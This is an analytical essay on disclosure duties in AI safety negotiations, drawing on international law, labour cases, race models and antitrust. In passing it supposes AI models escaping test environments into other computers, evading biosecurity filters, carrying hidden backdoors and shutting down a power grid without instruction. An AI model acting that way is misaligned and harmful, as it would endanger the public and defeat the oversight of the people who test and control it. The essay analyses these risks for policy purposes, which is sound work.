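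These duties all came from the treaty. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) would apply similar duties much more widely. The commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, drafted them for any lawful activity that risks significant physical harm in another country. Article 8 requires a state to notify the countries at risk and give them the technical information behind its assessment, including its analysis. The state must then wait up to six months for their response before it authorises the activity. Under Article 11, a country that has not been notified but has reasonable grounds for concern can ask about the activity and is entitled to a reasoned answer. Article 12 requires the countries to keep exchanging information while the activity continues.

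The articles are not a treaty, and the United Nations General Assembly "took note" of them (Pemmaraju, 2023, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*). In support of notification, the International Law Commission cited the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, in which the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships of mines in its waters. The judges based the duty to warn on "elementary considerations of humanity", so some duty to warn exists even without a treaty requiring it. But the case concerned a known danger in the state's own waters and ships that were sailing towards it.

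The 2001 articles fit AI badly because they cover only harm that flows from the physical nature of an activity. The International Law Commission gave the example of a weapons stockpile, where the articles cover the risk of an accidental explosion but not the risk that somebody later fires the weapons. On that reasoning, the articles probably don't cover a model that helps a criminal make a pathogen. There is a stronger case for covering a model that shuts down a neighbouring country's power grid without anyone's instruction, though a lawyer could still argue that software has no physical quality. The articles also bind only states, so they would reach the company in the example only through its government.

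### How far does confidentiality excuse silence?

Even a party with a duty to disclose can have a good reason to withhold part of what it knows. Detroit Edison, a power company, used psychological aptitude tests to decide promotions. While pursuing a grievance, its workers' union asked for the tests, answer sheets and scores. The company offered to give the tests and answer sheets to an industrial psychologist chosen by the union. According to the case summary on FindLaw, a legal website, the labour board rejected the offer and ordered the company to give the materials directly to the union, with some limits on their use.

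At the U.S. Supreme Court, the company's lawyer said that general disclosure "ruins the validity of the test" and that the company had already supplied studies of how well the tests worked. In *Detroit Edison Co. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1979), the justices held that the board had to balance the union's need against test secrecy and the employees' privacy, and that its order did not protect secrecy or privacy well enough. A month later, in *National Labor Relations Board v. The Detroit Edison Company* (1979), the Sixth Circuit refused to enforce direct delivery of the tests and answer sheets.

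If the questions in an AI safety test leak into a model's training data, the model may score well without being safe. A company can therefore reasonably refuse to circulate its questions, but this risk doesn't justify hiding the results.

Later labour cases put obligations on both sides. In an NLRB case, an employer refused to name its informants for fear of retaliation but offered the union no alternative, and the judge who heard the case found its defence insufficient. In another, which the law firm Jackson Lewis describes, a union ignored the employer's proposals for protecting confidential information, and the board held that the union alone was at fault for not getting the information.

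Article 14 of the 2001 articles applies the same idea to states. A state may withhold information that is vital to its national security or that concerns industrial secrets or intellectual property, but it must cooperate in good faith and provide "as much information as possible under the circumstances". The International Law Commission called this a narrow exception. It expected a state to describe, at least in general terms, the risk and the type and extent of harm others might suffer.

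A leaked trade secret mainly hurts its owner, but an information hazard, such as a method for getting past a biological-weapons filter, can hurt anyone if it leaks, including the rivals who asked for it. That risk justifies limiting what a party shares and with whom, but it rarely justifies telling nobody. The company in the example could warn every rival about the flaw and give the prompts that cause it only to the engineers who have to repair the filters.

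How a party handles a secret can help show whether it is withholding information in good faith. A party that is honestly protecting a secret can say that it has one, explain why, share everything else and look for a safer way to disclose what it held back. If a company says it fears a leak but won't show a safety result to even one trusted specialist, it probably has another reason as well. The parties may still honestly disagree about the risk, since specialists can leak too.

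### Does a party in AI talks have a duty to disclose?

No court or treaty offers a general test for AI safety talks. The one below combines conditions from the cases and articles above. A party that stays silent breaches good faith if:

1. the information is material to the shared risk or to the terms under discussion;
2. the other parties cannot get it elsewhere;
3. they rely on the party's participation, and so on its not hiding a fact of this kind;
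4. the party can share the information, at least in some form, at an acceptable cost.

Each premise removes a reason for letting negotiators keep their secrets. Marshall's rule, for example, assumed that both sides had equal access to the information, and a buyer of tobacco owes the seller no help in judging the market. If no reason for silence remains, the other parties are not really negotiating about the risk, because they don't know what it is. But every premise can be disputed.

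Materiality may be too easy to satisfy. Almost any fact about a new model could change somebody's mind, and a duty to report them all would make the few that matter hard to find. Early test results are also often wrong, and a false alarm could wreck the talks. These problems narrow the duty but don't remove it. The 2001 articles address the first by covering only significant risks, judged by the probability and size of the harm together, so a small chance of disaster counts. In *Pulp Mills*, the judges required Uruguay to inform the commission once its plans were developed enough for a preliminary assessment, without waiting for a full one. By analogy, a company could report a serious result early and say how uncertain it is.

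The access premise seems unfair to a company that has worked to find a flaw, since it paid people to look and its rivals could have done the same. Organ's lawyer argued similarly that his client had done nothing worse than "rising earlier in the morning". If every company must share what it finds, each has a reason to let the others do the testing. This is a serious drawback and a good reason to let companies keep or sell their testing methods, but it is a weaker reason to let them withhold a warning. The rivals still have to test and repair their own filters, and no amount of effort would let them test another company's unreleased model.

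Reliance is the weakest premise. Experienced negotiators expect one another to hold things back, and attending a meeting is not a promise to reveal everything. The International Court of Justice took a similar view in Bolivia's case against Chile, holding that silence can count as consent only if the situation calls for a response. The premise becomes plausible, however, when the purpose of the talks is to pool knowledge about risks, or when a party supports a term that it knows to be unsafe. The company in the example accepts a short testing period knowing that its rivals proposed it only because they trust their filters. The parties could settle the matter by agreeing at the first meeting to disclose any serious safety failure they know of.

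Some facts are dangerous to disclose in any form. Attackers learn where to look just from hearing that an attack works, and the disclosure can't be undone. Sometimes the danger comes from who receives the information. A government that describes a new hacking capability to a hostile government may be arming it. Where every form of disclosure carries such a danger, the party may keep the content to itself. Losing a better deal doesn't count as this kind of harm, because if it did, every useful secret could be withheld.

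Even when all four premises hold, silence in most current talks breaches an ethical duty, not a legal one. The duty in *Truitt* comes from a labour statute and that in *Pulp Mills* from a treaty, but AI companies have published no equivalent agreement among themselves. They could make the test binding by including it in such an agreement.

### How does the test work in practice?

A party that won't share a fact can still say that it is withholding something. The others then aren't misled into thinking there is nothing to tell, and they can ask questions, add a safety margin or postpone the decision. Whether this is enough for good faith depends on what the party is withholding and why.

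Suppose several companies negotiating safety rules are about to agree that a model needs extra safeguards if it scores above 70 per cent on a biology test. One company's unreleased model scored only 60 per cent, yet in a separate trial it guided untrained people through a dangerous laboratory procedure. The result shows that the threshold is too high or the test is wrong. The company's silence breaches good faith because only it has the model, the others take its support for the threshold as a sign that it knows of no such problem, and it can describe the result without describing the procedure. Stating openly that it is withholding a relevant result would at least stop the others from settling on 70. But they still wouldn't know whether to choose 50 or abandon the test, so the statement is not enough when the company could safely share the result.

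Now suppose that a company does report a dangerous capability. It tells the others that its model can find a way past the checks DNA suppliers use to stop people from ordering parts of a pathogen, and explains how serious the problem is, but keeps the method secret. This is close to what Article 14 requires of a state. The company has shared the material fact and withheld the part that would do the most harm if it leaked. The negotiators can set a rule without knowing the method, so the company only needs to tell them openly that it is withholding it. The DNA suppliers may need the details to repair their checks, and the company should find a safe way to share them. The other negotiators may also suspect the company of exaggerating to win stricter rules for its competitors. *Truitt* would entitle them to some proof, and an expert whom both sides trust could examine the evidence, as the psychologist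 would have done for Detroit Edison.

A company may also cancel the test before the talks begin because its managers suspect that the model would do badly. They then have no result to withhold, so a rule that only requires disclosing known facts would reward their ignorance. The 2001 articles close this gap for states. The International Law Commission explained that the duty to prevent harm includes a continuing duty to identify risky activities, and that a risk can exist even if the people responsible are unaware of it, because the standard is what a properly informed observer would have seen.

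Applied to companies, that would require the tests a competent outsider would consider necessary, but not every possible test. The managers still know that they suspect a problem and chose not to look for it, and both facts are material. They should say, "We have not tested this, and we decided not to," because "We are withholding something" would misleadingly suggest that a result exists. That disclosure may be enough if the others can run the test themselves. If only the company has access to the model, it should run the test or let somebody else do it, because the others would otherwise still be negotiating without knowing whether the problem exists.

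Governments have the strongest claim to secrecy. Suppose one government in the US–China dialogue has a classified AI system for attacking computer networks. It may keep the details secret, because the other side surely assumes that such systems exist and doesn't rely on being told about them, and because disclosure could destroy the system's value or help an opponent copy it. Saying at the start of the talks that it will not discuss military systems would normally be enough for good faith. It is better to exclude the whole category then, because suddenly refusing to discuss one capability would reveal that the government has it.

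That statement would no longer be enough if the system got out of control and began to spread through civilian networks abroad. The others would then be in a similar position to the British ships off Albania, and the government should warn them in time to protect themselves, even if it never explained how the system worked. Secrecy also doesn't justify a false assurance. If a government told the other side that humans approve every military use of AI while it ran a classified system without such approval, it would be lying about the subject of the talks.

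Finally, suppose a company gives the other parties a safety report that describes twelve tests its model passed and omits a thirteenth that it failed. Every sentence is accurate, but the report is a half-truth because its readers will think the company found no serious problem. Similarly, Uruguay's public summary was inadequate because it didn't give the commission the information it needed to judge the risk. A company may shorten a report or remove dangerous details, but not in a way that reverses the report's conclusion.

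Openly stating that something was left out can correct the deception if the statement is specific. From "We have left out one test of biological risk, which the model failed", readers learn that the twelve passes are not the full results, while the dangerous details stay private. "We have removed some material for security reasons" would still mislead, because most readers would assume that the missing pages contain methods and that the conclusions are complete.

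## Why do parties hide information about a danger they share?

A company that stays silent about a shared danger is still exposed to it. Its silence usually makes sense only because a warning would harm the company in some way, while much of the benefit would go to others.

### When is a warning worth its cost?

Two companies, A and B, have models with the same flaw, and only A has found it. There is a 20 per cent chance that the flaw will cause an accident, which would cost each company $100 million no matter whose model was responsible. If A warns B, the chance falls to 5 per cent. Each company's expected loss falls from $20 million to $5 million, so the warning is worth $15 million to each.

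But the warning also helps B catch up, because B no longer wastes months on a faulty design. If the lead A gives up is worth $10 million, A still gains $5 million by warning B. If the lead is worth $20 million, A loses $5 million by warning B and will stay silent if it counts only its own profits. Yet the warning would have saved the two companies $30 million in expected accident costs. Even if they lost the full $20 million, they would be $10 million better off together, and they may avoid some or all of that loss because customers who leave A may go to B.

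A stays silent because it ignores the $15 million that B would gain from a warning. It also ignores the public's gain, which would be another $150 million if the accident would cost the public $1 billion.

B could offer to pay for the warning. If the lead simply vanished, a payment of $10 million would leave each company $5 million better off. But B doesn't know there is a warning to buy. B also can't judge the price without a description of the flaw, and A can't describe the flaw without giving the warning away. A company that could sell warnings would also have a reason to make up false ones.

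The companies would do better to agree, before either has found a flaw, to share any they find. If each is equally likely to find the next flaw, each has an even chance of losing $5 million by giving the warning or gaining $15 million by receiving it, for an average gain of $5 million. But a company that expected to find more than three-quarters of the flaws would lose money by signing, so the more careful tester may refuse.

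Governments face the same choice, but with military advantage at stake instead of sales. An intelligence agency that finds a flaw in a rival country's models may want to keep it secret for use in an attack, even if its own country's models have the same flaw.

Fear of a lawsuit can also make a warning more expensive. Anyone hurt in a later accident could use a written warning as evidence that the company knew about the flaw and when it knew. If A's lawyers put that risk at $8 million and the lead is worth $10 million, the warning costs $18 million and A stays silent. The lawyers may also worry that talking to a competitor would break antitrust law.

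Withholding test results gives a company little protection against a lawsuit. A court can often order the company to hand them over, and a jury may think worse of a company that knew about a danger and told nobody. Fear of liability may therefore discourage companies from running tests more than it discourages them from reporting bad results.

Regulation can have a similar effect if the government hears about the warning and delays A's launch. If the delay applies to both companies, A keeps its lead and might even welcome the delay. But delaying only A, because only A reported a failure, punishes it for reporting. A company may also fear that news of one serious failure will help pass a law it has spent years opposing. Companies have little reason to admit this, so outsiders can't easily tell how much these fears matter.

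### Why would a rival doubt a warning?

So far B has believed whatever A tells it. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained why rivals often can't believe each other, even when both would benefit. He wanted to know why states fight when a settlement would leave both better off. In one of his examples, two states are dividing $100, and a war would cost each of them $20. If each had an even chance of winning, each would expect to get $30 from a war, so both would prefer any split that gave each more than $30. But if each is certain it would win, each expects $80, and no split of $100 can give both that much.

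The two states can't both be right, and they could find out who is wrong by comparing what they know. Fearon therefore argued that ignorance alone can't explain a war, and that something must stop the states from sharing their information. His answer was that each state wants to avoid a war but also wants a good deal, so it may exaggerate its strength to win concessions or hide its strength to keep an enemy from preparing.

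Each side knows that the other has these motives, so talk may achieve nothing. In Fearon's model, one state decides how much to take and the other decides whether to fight back. If the second state can bluff without penalty, the first generally takes the same amount whatever the second says, and war is as likely as if they had never spoken. German leaders in 1914 could have asked Britain whether it would fight, but the answer would have helped only if they could believe it.

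An AI company that wants a short testing period benefits from playing down a flaw, while one that has fallen behind might exaggerate a danger to make the leader stop. If B has only an even chance of acting on A's warning, the warning is worth $7.5 million to A instead of $15 million. A would then stay silent even if its lead were worth only $10 million.

This is less of a problem when B can check the warning. If A tells B which prompts get past the filter, B can try them right away. But B can't check a claim about A's unreleased model unless A gives somebody access to it.

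### How can openness expose a party's weaknesses?

States rarely agree to limit their weapons, perhaps because giving outsiders access can be dangerous. Inspectors who visit a military base to look for banned weapons also learn how to attack it. The usual explanation for the lack of agreements is that each state fears the other will cheat, but *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) points out that a state could remove the other's fear by letting inspectors in.

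An agreement must let inspectors see enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather use what they learn than keep the agreement. If inspectors need to visit 60 sites to catch cheating, and the inspected state is safe only if they visit fewer than 40, no agreement is possible. Coe and Vaynman call this the trade-off between transparency and security. In their model, states without this trade-off could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could allow as much inspection as they needed.

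Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections. They argue that Saddam Hussein's government feared the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow it. American intelligence agencies knew that Iraq had concealed weapons programmes in the past, so the lack of direct evidence didn't reassure them. The resulting suspicion contributed to the 2003 war. It had some basis, since Iraq planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended, but the Americans were wrong about what Iraq was hiding at the time.

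Britain resisted inspections between the world wars because it feared they would reveal how weak its forces were. The great powers still limited the building of their largest warships, which they could count by spying, without inspectors.

The trade-off is worse when the thing to be inspected is small, looks like a civilian product or is close to other secrets. All three are true of AI models. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) note in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that inspectors who visit a data centre to check how much computing power it has could also learn about its hardware's weaknesses and the security systems that protect it. A company may therefore have an honest reason to refuse an inspection even if its model is safe. That reason doesn't justify hiding the broken filter, because A can warn B about it without letting anyone into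 the building.

### Can knowing more make a race more dangerous?

Openness can also change how hard the parties compete. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between zero and some maximum, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

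A team gets 1 point if its own AI works and nothing if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 minus its *enmity* towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues compared three situations. The teams know nobody's capability, not even their own; or each team knows only its own; or every team knows everyone's. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

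| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, maximum capability 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

When two teams are bitter rivals and differ a lot in capability, making both teams' capabilities public raises the chance of disaster from 33 to 42 per cent. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When both capabilities are public, the leader cuts safety whenever its rival is close behind, even if both are strong. This makes disaster more likely because two teams are more likely to be close in capability than to both be weak.

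When there is less enmity and the maximum capability is lower, the race is safer if teams know one another's capabilities. All the teams are weak in this case and would take large risks if they knew only their own capability, but a team that can see it is clearly ahead can be careful and still expect to win.

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in both races. Armstrong and colleagues considered such ignorance fairly realistic in 2013, because nobody knew how hard powerful AI would be to build or which methods would work. Today's developers know much more about their own capabilities, so the useful comparison is between private and public knowledge.

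In this model the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. It uses a number called *decisiveness* to measure how much a lead in performance matters. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 52 per cent of the time when decisiveness is 1, and about 88 per cent of the time when it is 20.

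In a simulated race between hostile states, public knowledge of capabilities was safer than private knowledge when decisiveness (how much a lead in capability determines who wins) was below about 6, and more dangerous above that. If luck matters a lot, cutting safety gives little advantage, and states that can see each other's capabilities soon stop doing it. If a small lead almost guarantees victory, two states that discover they are close will both cut safety to get ahead.

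Emery-Xu and colleagues found examples of both effects in the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He hoped to discourage the Americans, but they believed they were behind and built missiles quickly. By 1961 they had 40 long-range missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. Honestly revealing Soviet strength might have prevented the build-up. But the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, publicly showed what Soviet rockets could do and started the space race. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because the researchers chose them to fit and each has other possible explanations.

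Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development and high near the end. If they are right, the case for disclosing a model's capabilities to rivals weakens as the race nears its end. However, both teams fixed who knew what at the start, rather than letting competitors decide what to disclose. Their results therefore compare open and secretive races but don't show what happens when one party chooses to share information.

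The 2013 model also left out negotiations, where the same information can help. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the model by letting companies promise to donate part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. This makes losing less painful, because the loser also values some of what the winner gives away. If the companies value the donations as much as their own profits, a promise to donate half halves the effective enmity. The paper found that making everyone's capabilities public often widened the range of promises that all the companies would accept. Sharing this information may therefore make it easier to agree to stop racing, even though it makes an uncontrolled race more dangerous.

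The party in the lead may choose to share technology. In *The IAEA Solution*, Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager model a bargain in which the leader shares some discoveries and the trailing party gives up a dangerous line of research. When the rewards for winning are high, the bargain works only if the gap between the two parties is neither too large nor too small.

### Can a party warn of a danger without revealing its strength?

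The results about racing concern capability, such as how close a company is to a much stronger model. The fact that the filter is broken concerns danger. B can't learn from it whether A is ahead, so it gives B little reason to race harder. B can use it to repair its own filter, which makes an accident less likely. The race models therefore give a reason to be careful about sharing information on capabilities, but not a good excuse for hiding a flaw like this one.

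Rivals have separated safety information from weapons secrets before. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the early devices were simple enough to describe without giving away secrets about the weapons. Both countries benefited because neither wanted an accidental nuclear war.

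AI makes it harder to share information about a danger because much of that information also reveals capability. If A's unreleased model breaks out of its test environment and into other computers, A can't report everything that happened without showing how well the model hacks. But A could tell B which part of the test environment failed, so that B could check its own. B would learn something about A's model from this, though much less than from a full report.

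A partial warning can also change A's decision. Suppose a full report would cost A a lead worth $20 million, as before, while a shorter warning would cost it $5 million and cut the chance of an accident from 20 to 8 per cent. That reduction in risk is worth $12 million to A, so A gains $7 million by giving the shorter warning.

Bucknall and colleagues looked at which kinds of safety research the United States and China, or other rivals, could do together. They considered four risks of working with a rival: advancing AI capabilities in general, helping the rival catch up, exposing other national secrets, and giving the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They concluded that two areas were relatively suitable:

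- **Verification methods**, which check claims about AI systems or the computers they run on. Rivals can often limit the checks to specific claims.
- **Shared procedures**, such as a common definition of an AI incident and rules for reporting one. These mostly write down what all sides already know.

They thought that shared computing facilities and methods for testing models would be harder. A good test for dangerous abilities has to draw out a model's best performance, and the techniques for doing so can also improve the model. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its answers on many tasks. The instruction was useful in tests, and developers later built it into some of their models. A rival can also use a test to measure its own progress towards a dangerous ability.

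Rivals could still work together on tests for false or biased answers, which reveal fewer secrets than tests for hacking. Early experiments suggest that they can evaluate models without revealing the test data. These are expert judgements about joint research, not measurements of what happened when rivals tried it. They also concern long projects more than urgent warnings, where delay may do more harm than some loss of secrecy.

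### Do people keep secrets in simulated AI races?

Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as governments and technology companies developing advanced AI, provides some evidence of how people behave under these pressures. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) collects the observations of three lead facilitators from 43 games between 2020 and 2024.

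Spying was widespread among players, and the theft of AI models or the methods behind them was among the most common events. Players in the role of companies tended to emphasise safety to governments but often gave it a lower priority in private, as a company might if it feared regulation. Even after players agreed to slow down and focus on safety, they struggled to trust one another, and deception was common. They usually managed to cooperate only when governments stepped in, for example by forming partnerships with companies or taking them over. But nearly all good outcomes required some coordination between competitors.

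The evidence consists mainly of what three people remembered from games they had run themselves, so it can't show how often players lied or what would have made them more honest. The game was also designed to resemble a race, and players who hid a danger didn't risk losing a real company or causing a real accident. The evidence suggests that people in a race readily turn to secrecy, even when they have come to learn about AI risks, but not that real companies do so as often.

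The thefts also cast doubt on how much A gains by staying silent. If B is likely to steal A's methods anyway, the lead A protects by not warning B is worth less than A thinks. B might steal the design of A's model without finding the test result that shows the flaw.

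## Does competition law stop AI companies from being candid with one another?

Warning a competitor about a safety flaw usually carries little risk under antitrust law (the American name for competition law). The risk is much greater when competitors share business plans or agree to slow down together. A lawyer might still advise the company with the broken filter to say nothing, because the companies with the most to tell each other about AI's dangers are competitors, and private dealings between competitors can draw antitrust scrutiny. That would usually be bad advice.

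### What does US antitrust law forbid?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". The plaintiff has to prove an agreement. A company that delays its own model for safety reasons doesn't violate Section 1, even if its rivals then do the same, as long as each decided for itself.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains that courts usually judge an agreement between competitors in one of two ways. Some agreements are illegal *per se*, which means the court condemns them without examining their effects. Fixing prices, dividing up a market and restricting output normally fall into this group. Two AI companies that agreed never to sell their safest models below a certain price would probably break the law even if they spent all the extra money on safety research. Courts judge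 most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing each agreement's benefits to competition against its harms.

Safety doesn't automatically count as good for competition. In 1978 an engineering society that forbade its members to bid against one another on price argued before the US Supreme Court that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected the argument because the rule of reason doesn't allow the claim that competition is itself harmful. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* warns that public safety is still a weak justification for restraints on competition. This is a serious problem for companies that want to pause together, but it matters less for companies that want to warn one another, because a warning doesn't restrain anybody.

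Companies can also get into legal trouble just by exchanging information. If three of them tell one another next year's prices, each can raise its own without worrying that the others will undercut it. A court may treat the exchange as evidence of a secret agreement, or find that the exchange itself harmed competition. Future prices, product plans and details of particular customers are the riskiest to share.

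The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private parties can all sue. Private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, so an illegal pact that cost subscribers $100 million could cost the companies $300 million. Federal officials' approval of a safety project doesn't stop a customer from suing over it.

### Which safety disclosures carry a legal risk?

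Felstead thinks most safety cooperation would probably survive a legal challenge. The table applies Felstead's analysis to four kinds of disclosure. The entry on training schedules extends Felstead's point about release dates. No court appears to have ruled on any of the four in an AI case.

| What the companies share | Example | How a court might see it | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report | How an AI agent got out of its test environment | Technical information about a past event | Low |
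| Test method | Questions and scoring for a test of biological risk | Joint research, which the court would weigh by its effects | Low, but higher if rivals also get access to unreleased models |
| Training schedule | The month when the next model will be ready | A business plan that helps rivals time their own launches | Substantial |
| Joint pause | A promise by all of them not to train a larger model before June | An agreement to restrict output | High, and possibly illegal per se |

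One document can contain both safe and risky information. If an incident report mentions that the agent was running on a model due out in March, the company can delete the date and send the rest. Risky information is harder to remove when a company shares access to an unreleased model, because a rival who tests it can see roughly how close it is to launch. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models that were already public. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that fear of regulators may have been the reason, though ordinary commercial secrecy would explain it just as well.

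The joint pause is the hardest case. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which a developer stops work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. It notifies the other developers, who stop work on similar models, and everyone resumes once adequate safeguards are in place. Felstead goes through four ways of setting this up:

- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure, there is little risk because there is no agreement.
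- If the companies sign a contract to pause, the risk is considerable, because they have agreed to limit what they develop and sell.
- If each company signs separately with the same auditor and promises to stop whenever the auditor reports a failure elsewhere, one company's failure still halts another's work. An independent auditor and objective tests would at least give the companies an argument for the rule of reason.
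- If a law requires the pause, obeying it doesn't violate antitrust law.

When a company warns its rivals about a model, the legal risk depends mainly on what the companies have promised to do when they receive such a warning. A company can therefore tell its rivals that a model failed a test and leave them to decide what to do, but it should not add that it will hold back its own model if they hold back theirs.

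### How did carmakers' technical talks become a cartel?

In July 2021 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million over their talks with Daimler about cleaning diesel exhaust. The companies had held regular technical meetings about a system that injects AdBlue, a urea solution, into the exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides. Using more AdBlue cleans the exhaust better but requires a larger tank or more frequent refills.

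From 2009 to 2014, the carmakers coordinated the size of their AdBlue tanks and the distance a car could travel between refills. They also told one another how much AdBlue they expected an average car to use. Each could then be confident that the others wouldn't clean their exhaust better than the law required, although they all had the technology to do so. Daimler paid no fine because it had told the Commission about the cartel.

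This was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on limits to technical development, with no price fixing involved. The Commission did not object to other parts of the cooperation, including a standard filler neck for the tank, quality standards for AdBlue and a joint software platform for controlling the dose.

AI companies could break competition law in the same way without noticing. A common format for incident reports resembles the carmakers' common filler neck, since it helps everyone and leaves each company free to build a safer product. An understanding that nobody will test more thoroughly than the law requires resembles the carmakers' agreement on tanks. The AI companies' engineers might reach that understanding in the same meeting, after legitimately exchanging test results. A body that writes safety standards should therefore leave every member free to exceed them. Even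 a minimum standard can raise a separate problem if it delays everyone's products, as an agreed testing period would.

### Do the companies need an exemption?

Anthropic proposed a waiver that would cover "certain kinds of safety conversations", as Dario Amodei put it in his essay of 12 September 2026, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). OpenAI thinks the waiver is unnecessary.

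Both companies may be right, because they were talking about slightly different things. OpenAI's view makes sense for talks about tests and flaws. Amodei also wanted the industry to slow down together, and the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat a commitment to do so as a restriction on output or innovation.

Six days after the essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. They want to represent everyone in the country who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok. They say the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. As evidence, they point to the other leaders' public support for Amodei's proposal on the day he published it. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several companies acknowledged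 the competitive pressure not to slow down alone (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down by itself or, as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes, to companies asking the government for regulation. Their difficulty is proving that the companies made an agreement. American courts require more than similar behaviour, and four executives who publicly support the same idea haven't necessarily promised one another anything. Private commitments between the companies would make the case much stronger. No ruling seems to have appeared by early December, when a lawsuit this new would normally still be in its first stages. Even if the lawsuit fails, it may make companies more guarded, because a plaintiff who gets past those stages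 can demand records of what they said to one another.

Antitrust officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, invited any AI company with a concern to discuss it.

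Many antitrust specialists would also rather work with existing law. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Several experts cite a 2014 statement by the Justice Department and the FTC that antitrust law should not get in the way of sharing information about cyberattacks. Officials could issue a similar statement on AI, and the Justice Department is reportedly considering new guidance. Such a statement would be quicker than legislation and wouldn't protect companies that used safety work as cover for anticompetitive conduct.

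The best evidence on the other side is testimony by Chris Meserole, director of the Frontier Model Forum, which Just Security quotes. It concerns *distillation*, in which somebody trains a copycat model on the answers of a better one. American companies say that Chinese developers do this to them on a large scale. Meserole testified that the Forum's members had been cautious even about discussing how to detect it, and that they hadn't discussed how to counter it because of antitrust concerns. If so, fear of the law has kept companies from talking freely about a threat they would all like to stop.

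The article recommends a bill that its writers helped to develop. Distillation is also a harder case than most safety topics, because the obvious remedy is for rivals to refuse the same customers, which may look like a boycott. But the article also describes a more ordinary obstacle. A researcher who finds a flaw has to ask the company's lawyers before calling a competitor, and the lawyers can't answer quickly. In December 2024, the government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, over Ferguson's dissent. A company can ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan, but the answer often takes months, and the department may decline to give one.

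Guidance would probably be enough to get companies to share most warnings. It would do less to enable a joint pause, because a policy statement can't stop subscribers or a state from suing. Companies were still unsure whether they could legally exchange cybersecurity information after the official statement in 2014, so Congress passed a law protecting those exchanges in 2015.

### What would the Schiff–Banks bill allow?

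The 2015 law is the model for the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which the Democrat Adam Schiff and the Republican Jim Banks introduced on 23 July, several weeks before Amodei's essay. It lists the risks it covers, including help with biological weapons, loss of human control over an AI system, and theft of models by hostile countries. The bill would then protect two kinds of conduct from antitrust claims:

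1. Companies could exchange information about these risks, or help one another deal with them, in good faith and for that purpose alone.
2. They could agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI for the sole purpose of reducing these risks, if they first sent the Justice Department a written notice of the risk and the planned restriction.

A company relying on the exemption would have to prove its good faith and purpose. A company receiving information would need internal controls to stop its staff from using it for any other purpose. The protection for exchanging information doesn't cover price-fixing, market division or boycotts. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop a joint plan that was likely to make the risks worse overall.

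The warning about the filter would clearly qualify, since the flaw could help somebody make a biological weapon. A training schedule on its own probably wouldn't, unless the companies needed it to deal with a particular danger. But the bill only permits sharing, so the company in the example could still say nothing. The bill uses "good faith", which it doesn't define, to describe the motives of those who do share.

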